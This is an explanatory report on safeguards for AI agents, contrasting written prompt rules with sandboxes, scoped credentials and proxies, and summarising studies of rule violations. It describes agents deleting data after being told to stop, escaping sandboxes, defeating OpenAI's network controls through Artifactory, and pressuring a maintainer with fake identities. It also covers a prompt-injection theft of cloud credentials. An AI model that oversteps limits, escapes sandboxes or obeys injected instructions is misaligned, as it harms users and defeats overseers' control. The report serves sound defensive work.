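Deciding who gets access, and remembering to withdraw it, can still be administrative. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately afterwards. If a program revokes them, the whole arrangement is an engineering control. If staff are supposed to revoke them after every task, the barrier depends on a procedure that people will sometimes forget. The Forum also notes that this approach works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox, because the agent would need the same permissions each time.

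### What "administrative" means in information security

Security professionals use the word "administrative" in a different sense. They commonly divide safeguards into administrative (such as policies and staff training), technical (such as encryption and passwords) and physical (such as locks on a server room). This division sorts safeguards by type but doesn't rank them, and an organisation normally needs all three kinds.

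The same safeguard can be classified differently in the two vocabularies. A sandbox and a filter model are both technical, although only the sandbox works without judgement. A lock on the server room is physical, but in the hierarchy of controls it would be an engineering control. The most awkward case is a written rule in an agent's prompt. A security auditor could easily list it as technical because it is text that a program loads into a model, but in the hierarchy it is administrative. A company that reports "technical safeguards against deletion" could therefore have only a sentence in a prompt.

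Frameworks written for agents mostly sort safeguards in other ways too. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* describes a scheme that files each control under the principles it serves. For example, sandboxing comes under safety and security, and a human approval gate comes under safety and fundamental rights. The scheme gives the reason for each control but doesn't help much in choosing between two that serve the same principle.

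*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) ranks controls in three levels by how critical they are. The top level, "Cardinal controls", contains fundamental requirements. The hierarchy of controls instead ranks controls by expected effectiveness, and the two orders could easily differ. For example, an organisation might reasonably treat a written incident procedure as essential while expecting it to prevent less harm than a read-only key.

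Many software teams rely instead on defence in depth, several layers of protection in case one fails. Schwab supports this but thinks it works badly without a ranking, because teams asked only for more layers tend to add weak ones and overlook the chance to remove the hazard altogether. He suggests tagging each proposed fix with its level after an incident, so that a team can see when all its fixes are administrative controls, which rank low. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about agents, which is that checking actions as they happen usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools and a poorly defined job. It argues that some controls belong in the system's architecture, in network isolation or in how people organise the work.

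### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to a hierarchy of controls. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which covers risk management for high-risk AI systems. Article 9(5) requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, both for each hazard and overall. In choosing measures, the provider must ensure:

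- (a) elimination or reduction of risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
- (b) where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that "cannot be eliminated";
- (c) information for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and training for them where appropriate.

This looks a lot like Jensen's three priorities, with design first, added protections next, and information and training last. The ranking of points (a), (b) and (c) is implied by the Article's wording rather than stated, because point (b) covers risks that remain after the provider has done what it can through design. A provider that warned deployers about a risk it could feasibly have designed out would seem to fall short of point (a). As in the workplace, information and training are still necessary when the earlier measures have gone well.

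The match isn't exact, because point (a) groups elimination with reduction, and "design and development" could cover both removing a dangerous tool and training the model to avoid using it. The two-question test separates these, because training leaves nothing outside the model to stop a deletion. A provider could therefore follow the Article's order and still rely heavily on the model's behaviour.

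Article 9 also has a narrower purpose than the ranking in the table. It concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a coding agent doesn't become a high-risk system just because it could delete a company's database.

These duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission gives the later date as the end of the Act's roll-out. The regulation explains that delays with technical standards and national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

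### Work-design and software-design controls

NIOSH, the source of the five-level pyramid, has also supported work on controls for AI, though the aim of that work is to protect workers from AI systems. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) summarises an article by Sadowski that uses a chemical factory run by algorithms as its example. Sadowski argues that software can't directly create a new physical hazard, but it can change the risk from the machines and chemicals it controls. It can also directly cause psychological and social hazards by changing how people's work is organised and what skills they need.

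Sadowski divides controls by who can apply them. The organisation using the system can apply work-design controls itself, but the software's developers, who may work for an outside vendor, have to apply software-design controls. He based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and offers it as a starting point for research.

Sadowski had a different danger in mind, but the distinction is useful for agents because it doesn't follow the ranking of the five levels. A company that buys an agent can write rules for it, which is an administrative control, but it can also withhold a tool or issue a read-only key, which both rank higher. The company therefore can't blame the vendor for every missing barrier.

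Customers can't build some barriers themselves. Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's settings file run an attacker's commands before the program had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed it by making the program wait for the answer before reading those settings. A customer couldn't have made that change, and a written rule wouldn't have helped, because the commands ran without the model choosing anything. A customer could have used substitution, by opening unfamiliar projects only on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

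## Written rules as administrative controls

A written rule is usually the first safeguard people give an agent, because it takes seconds to write and needs no engineering. It often works well, but it sometimes fails because of how the model handles the text.

### How a rule acts on a model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, and a written rule works by shifting them. If the rule "never delete production data" is effective, the model becomes much less likely to write a deletion command and more likely to ask for permission.

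Nothing in this process compares the finished command with the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as drawing its next action *a* from a distribution π(*a* | *H*), where *H* is the text in the model's context. An unsafe action is one that the agent can execute but its operator hasn't authorised. A written rule changes *H*, and with it the probability of each action, but the agent can still execute everything it could before.

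As a result, compliance varies from run to run. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post from Amazon's cloud computing business, notes that the same prompt can lead to a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next. Small failure rates also add up over a long job. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 500 opportunities is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

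A model also has no memory of earlier calls except what the program sends it again. A carpenter who reads a sign about a blade on Monday still knows about the blade on Friday, but an agent follows a rule only while the rule is in the prompt, unless training has already taught the model to avoid the action.

### How much a rule changes behaviour

Several research groups have tested the same agents with and without a rule. In June 2025 Anthropic put then-current models into staged office scenarios where they could blackmail an executive. An explicit instruction against such behaviour made blackmail rarer but didn't end it. Newer experiments use more ordinary tasks.

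In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, then some unrelated work, then a request that would break the rule. One rule banned purchases above $100, and another banned email to anyone outside the company. A program checked each tool call for the forbidden effect, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's behaviour.

Ying and colleagues used simulated workplace tasks that the agent could always finish without breaking the rules. In one, the agent was supposed to prepare the withdrawal of a faulty software release, then wait for the release owner's approval. In some runs, the program replaced the conversation with a summary that left out the requirement to wait for approval.

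*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a harder situation, in which the prompt included an organisation's policies but left out the facts about particular people and files that the agent needed to apply them.

| Experiment | Models | Runs per condition | Violations without the rule | Violations with the rule in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 7 | 189 | 47% | 0% |
| Ying and colleagues, ten tasks | 5 | 250 | 62% | 0% |
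| Ying and colleagues, six other tasks | 5 | 300 | 55% | 9.3% |
| *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* | 5 | 300 | 95.3% | 40.7% |

These effects are large, and much better than most training programmes achieve with human workers. They are evidence that written rules change how AI agents behave.

Even with no violations in 250 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which could mean several violations a month for a busy agent. The evidence is also limited because the tasks were short simulations with one tempting action each.

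The 9.3% violation rate is an average across six tasks, but Ying and colleagues' breakdown by task implies that all 28 violations came from one of them. In that task, the agent had to recover a missing research file and could contact an outside service that was off limits. With the rule in view, the agents broke it in 28 of 50 runs on that task and in none of the 250 runs on the other five. Ying and colleagues call the mechanism "path exhaustion", which presumably means that the agent had tried the obvious permitted routes. A company that tested its rule only on the other five tasks would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly.

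In half of the runs on the six tasks, the researchers removed the forbidden action. The agents then committed no violations in 600 runs, whether or not they had the rule. This is true almost by definition, because an action counted as a violation only if it had a visible effect, but it is also the practical advantage of an engineering control.

A written rule adds less when the model would have complied anyway. Chen separated "soft" company policies, such as the spending limit, from "hard" norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often respect without being told. When the program summarised the conversation, which could drop the rule, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the soft policies and by only 6 for the hard norms. Written rules therefore matter most for requirements particular to one organisation, which no model could have learned in training.

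### Rules that the model misreads or cannot apply

The simplest failure is misreading, just as a worker might misunderstand a sign. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two older models on tasks involving forbidden transfers. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of the complex scenarios, and the researchers attributed most of its bad advice to misreading.

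The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, never gave advice that broke the rules, but once it had tools, it attempted or carried out forbidden transfers in 63% of the ordinary scenarios and 85% of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, a trainee can pass the written safety test and then skip the procedure on the shop floor. Asking a model about a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the rule. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages probably don't apply to them, but any model is still worth testing for a gap between what it says and what it does.

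Sometimes the agent understands the rule and still can't apply it. This likely explains the high rate of 40.7% in the last row of the table. If a company tells its agent not to send confidential files to suppliers, but the agent can't see which files are confidential, better wording won't help. A builder who is told not to drill into live cables but has no wiring plan is in the same position.

A rule's wording may also not cover the action. "Never delete production data" doesn't forbid overwriting the data, or revoking the key that the company's other programs use to reach it. Workplace procedures have the same gaps, and experienced workers fill them by thinking about what the procedures are for. Models can do this too, but the person who wrote the rule can't count on it.

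### Rules lost in summaries

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. *AI Instructions Are Not Controls* (Reiser, 2026) reproduces part of what followed. The agent decided to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it three times to stop, but it kept deleting emails across several accounts until she ran to her computer and killed the process.

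One possible explanation is that the agent had lost the instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session gets close to the limit, the program usually has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has it.

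In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The program summarised the session after 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions. After the summary, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction.

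This shows the explanation is plausible, but doesn't prove it is what happened to Yue. A lost rule also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after three new messages telling it to stop.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, but the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. One summary they reproduce had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam, so the repeated instruction may have conflicted with the summary's description of the task.

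Prohibitions seem especially likely to disappear when a session is summarized. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a model to identify 269 requirements that users had set before a summary in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The exact figures are uncertain, because models also did the sorting and judging, and a different judge put the overall loss at 24.5% rather than 19%. Still, the gap between the categories is wide.

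Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue its task, so it can leave out a prohibition, which the agent needs only to continue correctly. An instruction typed into the conversation may also exist nowhere else, although the agent can recover much of the task from its own files.

Repeated summaries make the loss worse, because each one starts from the last. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, even though the request for a summary specifically asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing rules led to cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first summary.

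Two other experiments make the causal link clearer. On four of their tasks, Ying and colleagues compared summaries that kept the rule with summaries that omitted it. Shortening the conversation led to no violations in 100 runs when the summary kept the rule, but the agents broke the rule in 87% of runs when the summary omitted it.

Chen let the models write their own summaries, and the violation rate across all seven rose from 0% to 30%. The rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. In a smaller test on the soft policies, agents running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries and in 53% when a DeepSeek model did. An organisation that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore weaken its rules without noticing.

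The closest workplace counterpart is a shift handover in which the outgoing team forgets to pass on a warning. The comparison is loose because the incoming workers would still have their training and would probably recognise an obviously dangerous machine. Workers also remember a rule they have followed all morning, even if someone shortens the logbook.

This failure can be fixed fairly easily by storing rules separately and putting them back into the prompt after every summary. When Chen did this, violations returned to 0% across all seven models, and the prompt grew by about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect users' constraints into a list as they appeared, and more than 90% of them survived. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rules were in the system message (the operator's standing text, which many programs leave out of the summary), but they rose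 by 50 points when the same rules came from a user's instruction.

A program that restores a rule is like a machine that repaints a warning sign every night. It keeps the rule in place, but the rule still isn't a barrier because it works only if the agent obeys it.

### Rules outweighed by the task

An agent can break a rule that is in its context because the rule conflicts with its task. This failure most resembles those in workplaces, where people skip procedures under pressure to meet production targets.

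*Concordat* (2026) tested customer service agents that needed an explicit yes from the customer before changing anything. The agents always followed the rule with cooperative customers. Under pressure from difficult customers, an agent running on a Claude Haiku model broke it in 29 of 128 runs, and one running on GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. *Concordat* also tested an agent that could not access the tools for making changes until the customer said yes, and it made no unconfirmed changes.

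The benchmark's ordinary score didn't detect the violations because it measured only whether the right change had been made by the end. In 13 runs, the standard agent passed and the restricted one failed. In 11 of these, the restricted agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent had broken the rule by making the change. A manager who looked only at completed tasks would have preferred the agent that broke the rule.

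Some kinds of pressure have a weaker effect. Ying and colleagues added urgency to some tasks, such as an imminent release. When the rule was missing, this raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, a far smaller increase than removing the rule caused. Repeated pushback from a customer may affect a model more than a deadline mentioned once in the prompt.

These violations occur even when the model remembers the rule. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models a research brief with fixed constraints and then repeatedly asked for improvements, such as a more novel proposal. When asked, the models restated the constraints with about 97% accuracy, but their proposals drifted from them. Each model recited the constraints correctly yet broke or stretched at least one in some of its runs, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama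 3.3 70B.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. They come from Claude Opus 4.6, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the cases Opus flagged were stretched constraints rather than outright violations. Human raters, who didn't know which condition they were rating, found a violation in 7.7% of single-request proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The models were writing research plans, not operating tools, so the study is better evidence of why rules fail than of how often an agent would delete something.

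An agent's assurance that it remembers a rule is weak evidence that it does. Oerther, Oerther and Gadhamshetty accept this in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Intern* but still propose regular checks. The user sends a numbered trigger word during a session, and the model has to give the matching reply from its instruction file. If the reply is wrong, the user should restart the session. A correct reply shows only that the model could reach that part of the file at that moment. These checks are a form of supervision, so they are an administrative control that supports another one, the written rules.

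Models can also stop following a rule that is still in the prompt. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models on a simulated software fault. Some rules required an action, such as quoting the incident number, and others prohibited one, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 quoted the number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern, while the fourth, Google's Gemma 4 31B, followed both kinds of rule. Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of other text, which reduces the model's attention to the rule.

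Bullet points are harmless, and nobody has shown that a ban on leaking passwords would fade as quickly as a ban on bullet points. If it did, a company monitoring the agent could miss the problem, because an agent that still put the right reference number on every report would look obedient. Similarly, workers can stop noticing a sign that has been on the wall for a long time while still signing the daily checklist.

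### Rules contradicted by other text

Everything in a prompt can influence a model, including the record of its own earlier actions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that was allowed to share some information with a larger model in the cloud but had to withhold the rest. After correctly sending two permitted email addresses, it also sent a restricted one. When the two earlier questions were about room numbers instead, it refused to send the restricted address. The two correct answers had set a pattern of sending email addresses, and the model continued it.

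People form habits in much the same way. A clerk who has approved ten similar forms is more likely to approve the eleventh without checking it carefully. An employer can rotate clerks to break the habit, and an agent's operator can start a new session, which removes the earlier steps completely.

Prompt injection deliberately introduces an instruction that contradicts the agent's written rules, and it has no good counterpart in workplace safety. The nearest would be a stranger sneaking into the shop and putting up a sign saying that the machine guard is no longer necessary. Safety managers don't normally plan for forged signs, but anyone whose agent reads email or web pages has to plan for injected instructions.

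### Whether a rule counts as a control

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and three AWS security specialists wrote in their guidance that "the model is never the control". In their example, as Help Net Security reports it, an agent is prompted to show each user only what that user may see. Anyone who can persuade the agent to do otherwise will see more. They say prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", and would instead limit the database query to the user's own permissions, so that restricted records never reach the model.

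They also recommend having a program refuse every tool call that a policy doesn't expressly allow. For emergencies, they recommend automatic cut-offs that suspend an agent without human confirmation, because an agent that receives a warning won't stop and reconsider as a person would.

That last claim is too strong for how agents usually behave. In the experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues, agents that could see a rule nearly always held back. But the claim fairly describes Yue's agent, and a security team has to plan for agents that don't stop.

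Two other incidents fit the guidance's argument. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. A code freeze announced in words is an administrative control, and the agent could still reach the database. If the database had rejected all changes until someone lifted the freeze, the outcome wouldn't have depended on whether the agent obeyed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model it had built for long-running tasks had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. This is harder to repair than the Replit deletion because other people may copy a public post before anyone takes it down.

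Reiser, who runs a security company, agrees that instructions are not controls and compares them to "Please don't steal" signs. But he thinks the usual alternatives (sandboxes, permissions and human sign-off) limit companies to perhaps 10% of the value agents could provide. He recommends software that learns an agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. He gives no evidence for the 10%, and his company sells behavioural monitoring. His underlying complaint is still reasonable, because a barrier strict enough to stop every harmful action will usually stop some useful ones.

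Much of this dispute is about what "control" means. Under the workplace definition, a sentence that cuts violations from 47% to 0% is clearly a control. Security specialists tend to use the word only for something that still works when an attacker is trying to get past it. Written rules and most warning signs don't meet that standard.

The hierarchy seems better for planning, since it treats a rule as having some value but ranks it low. The AWS and SANS slogan is still useful for correcting one mistake, which is listing a sentence in a prompt as the safeguard against something that must never happen. A rule can make such an event rarer, but it doesn't limit the damage when the event occurs.

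### What rules do that barriers cannot

A barrier can act only on what a program can recognise, such as a command, an address or an amount of money. Chen's $100 spending limit is easy to turn into a barrier, because a payment tool can compare two numbers. Chen also set a rule about which channel to use for status reports. To enforce it, a program would first have to work out whether an email was a status report, which takes judgement.

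Many instructions are of this second kind. No permission setting can make an agent write politely to a grieving customer or prefer a slow, careful fix to a quick one. Kruthof chose research plans for a similar reason. A faulty change to a program will fail a test, but a plan with an unreported budget overrun looks as complete as one that stays within budget.

Rules can also give the agent an alternative to a prohibited action. A database that rejects a command returns only an error, and the agent may then look for another way to do the same thing. A rule can instruct the agent to prepare the change, explain why it is needed and wait for the release owner. For the same reason, it makes sense to describe a sandbox in the prompt, as Codex does. The agent will probably then waste less time trying actions that the sandbox blocks.

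Stating a rule's purpose may help with cases its author didn't foresee. "Never delete production data, because customers rely on it and we can't always restore it" also gives the model some reason to avoid overwriting the data. The compliance figures above don't isolate the effect of adding a reason, so this is an inference from how people use rules.

A clear rule needn't make the agent overcautious either. Chen also gave three models permitted versions of the forbidden requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. The models completed 99% of these when the program kept the rule separate in the prompt, and 90% when the rule was in the ordinary conversation.

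A company could review each line of its agent's instruction file to see whether a program could check that rule. The payment tool can enforce "Don't spend more than $100", and the written version can stay as an explanation. "Be careful with customers who seem upset" has to remain a written rule, and the company should expect the agent to break it occasionally.

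## Sandboxes and restricted credentials as engineering controls

A sandbox can restrict an agent because ordinary programs can open files or use the network only through the kernel, the core part of the operating system, which carries out or denies each request. The request doesn't include a reason, so the result is the same whether the agent has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions.

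### From request to refusal

Suppose a coding agent is working in a folder that contains a customer list, and a web page persuades it to upload the list to a stranger's website. The sandbox allows network traffic only through a proxy, which is a program that forwards traffic to approved addresses. The agent writes a script to do the upload, and the attempt goes as follows:

1. The model asks the harness to run the script.
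2. The harness compares the command with its permission rules. The command says only to run a script in the project folder, which the agent does all day, so the harness allows it.
3. The harness starts the script inside the sandbox. The script launches a second program to do the upload, and the operating system puts the same limits on that program.
4. The second program asks the kernel for a connection to the website, but the kernel will connect it only to the proxy.
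5. The proxy looks for the website on its list of approved addresses, doesn't find it and refuses.
6. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model chooses what to do next.

The check at step 2 fails because it comes too early. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before running it, but can't see or control what the resulting program does. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, adds that an agent with permission to run its own code can use that code to get around any check made beforehand. A coding agent needs to run code to be of much use, so forbidding it to do so isn't practical.

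Step 6 matters too, because the model may look for another way out instead of stopping. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

### What each limit covers

File-system limits control which files an agent can read or change. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers it mandatory to block writing outside the project folder but only recommends blocking reading. It treats the write block as mandatory because some files elsewhere on a computer contain commands that run automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal. An agent that can edit one of these files can add a command that later runs outside the sandbox. The agent's own settings files carry a similar risk, so NVIDIA would let only the user edit them, even inside the project folder.

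Claude Cowork can share a folder in a mode that lets Claude read and change files but not delete them. This comes close to enforcing the rule "never delete", although an agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it.

Network limits stop data from leaving and make it harder for an attacker to control the machine from outside. NVIDIA recommends allowing a short list of approved addresses and requiring a person's approval for any others. It also wants organisations to be able to ban some addresses so that no employee can approve them.

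Ordinary sandboxes share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so code that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the whole machine. A virtual machine protects against this by having its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer and still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork, two sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working if an agent took it over. NVIDIA says the running time a virtual machine adds is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

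These limits protect the computer where the agent runs, but much of what a company cares about is elsewhere. Scott Logic points out that agents are most useful when they can both read from and make changes in services such as code repositories and issue trackers. A developer who connects enough of these services can end up giving a carefully sandboxed agent most of the privileges it would have had without the sandbox.

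On those services, the agent's credential limits what it can do. The credential can be narrow, like a read-only key, and also short-lived, so that it soon becomes useless to anyone who steals it. NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those that the current task needs. Ideally they come from a broker, a separate program that issues short-lived tokens on request, so the agent never sees a long-lived key. As Anthropic says, a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected workaround or an attacker. But the agent can still misuse the access it has, for example by deleting records if its token allows deletion.

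### Three products with different barriers

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its products shows how a company chooses between these limits. The company's three main agent products use different forms of isolation.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the agent could damage | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | In a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | Little beyond that environment, which lasts one session | Nothing |
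| Claude Code | On the user's computer, in an operating-system sandbox | The project folder | Judge commands that need approval |
| Claude Cowork | On the user's computer, in a virtual machine | The folders the user has shared | Choose which folders to share |

The differences depend partly on who uses each product. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a command and judge whether it is safe. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork users to make that judgment. Anthropic concludes that the boundary should have no exceptions if users can't judge them.

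Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, command and network connection, and within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allows reading, permits changes inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. This is a good result for an engineering control, because many machine guards slow work down, and so workers bypass them.

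The sandbox still has a weakness because a process outside it decides, for each command, whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive injection or a tired user can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such process, since the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and nothing could grant an exception.

That design was safer but less reliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, but Claude still runs code inside it. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which of those tools to allow, so an administrative control has replaced the virtual machine's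 barrier for those tools.

### A disguised theft

In February 2026, during a controlled internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code. The prompt came in what looked like an ordinary email asking for help. Most of the prompt was routine setup instructions, but one part told Claude to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send an encoded copy to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt.

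Anthropic's training and filters had little to detect, because they depend on signs that an agent is departing from what the user wants, and here the user had pasted in the instructions. An approval prompt probably would not have helped much either, since it would have gone to the employee who had just been deceived. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

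Restricting file access would have kept Claude from reading the credentials, and restricting network access would have kept it from sending them. Anthropic considers such limits the only defence that works in this situation. It didn't report repeating the test with them in place, but the claim is fairly safe, because a program that can't open a file can't send its contents. Keeping cloud credentials off the laptop would also have worked, and would count as elimination.

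How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings, however. According to Scott Logic, the sandbox for Claude Code's shell tool by default lets programs read the entire computer and the user's environment variables, which often include keys. With those defaults, a sandboxed Claude could still have read the credentials. Only the network limit would have prevented the theft, and it would have failed if the employee had approved the connection.

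The 24 successes came from repeated runs of one prompt, written by someone who knew the product well, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often such tricks work on Claude in general. But they show that a single well-disguised request can succeed almost every time, which means a company can't count on the model to catch it on a second or third attempt.

The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff discussed it on Anthropic's internal chat, someone noticed that some of the company's agents read those messages. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the instructions.

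### Barriers that let harm through

Cowork's network limit failed in a way its designers hadn't considered. Its list of approved addresses included Anthropic's own API, the interface that programs use to reach Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside report showed that a malicious file in a shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. A saw guard has a similar problem, because the opening it needs for the timber may also admit a hand.

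Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as permission to use everything available at that address. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes traffic to the API only if the traffic carries the session's own token.

An otherwise sound control can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws with this pattern, including the one that let Claude Code act on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic now advises developers to treat a newly opened project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

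Across its products, Anthropic found that standard parts such as hypervisors held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. Attackers and researchers have spent years looking for flaws in the standard parts, but nobody outside the company had tested Anthropic's proxy as thoroughly. This is a good reason to build the barrier from established components. But an established product can still be unsafe to place within an agent's reach, as OpenAI discovered later in 2026.

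Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install security software that tracks what programs do on employees' computers. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, and the software can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A company that adopts a stronger barrier may therefore take longer to notice when something goes wrong inside the barrier.

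### Missing, misconfigured and defeated barriers

In July and August 2026 three organisations disclosed that agents had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. One organisation had deliberately left out the barrier between the agents and the internet, another wrongly believed it was in place, and the third had a working barrier that its agents got past. News coverage often grouped the cases together despite these differences.

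The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left out one barrier by giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

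In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI had a sandbox around its internal systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it wasn't designed to protect anyone outside AISI. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off real systems or avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that trained models needed such instructions. The case is therefore more an example of what can happen without either a barrier or a written rule than a failure of engineering controls.

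After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment had left the barrier misconfigured and the connection open.

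Claude mostly assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. It relied on weak passwords and similar basic flaws, not advanced techniques. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, Claude had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that the environment was simulated.

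In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout describes the underlying problem as a mismatch between the boundary set out in the instructions and the one the technology enforced. The false statement in the prompt was probably worse than saying nothing, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real targets as fake.

Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. That description fits the open connection, but it doesn't fully explain what the models did next. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped when it realised this. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment "of this severity".

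*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how AI agents got past OpenAI's sandbox during a hacking test. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. Although OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to send their own requests outside.

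OpenAI's technical report shows that some of the other barriers worked for a while. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its test and then tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It got out only by going through Artifactory, which the controls allowed to connect.

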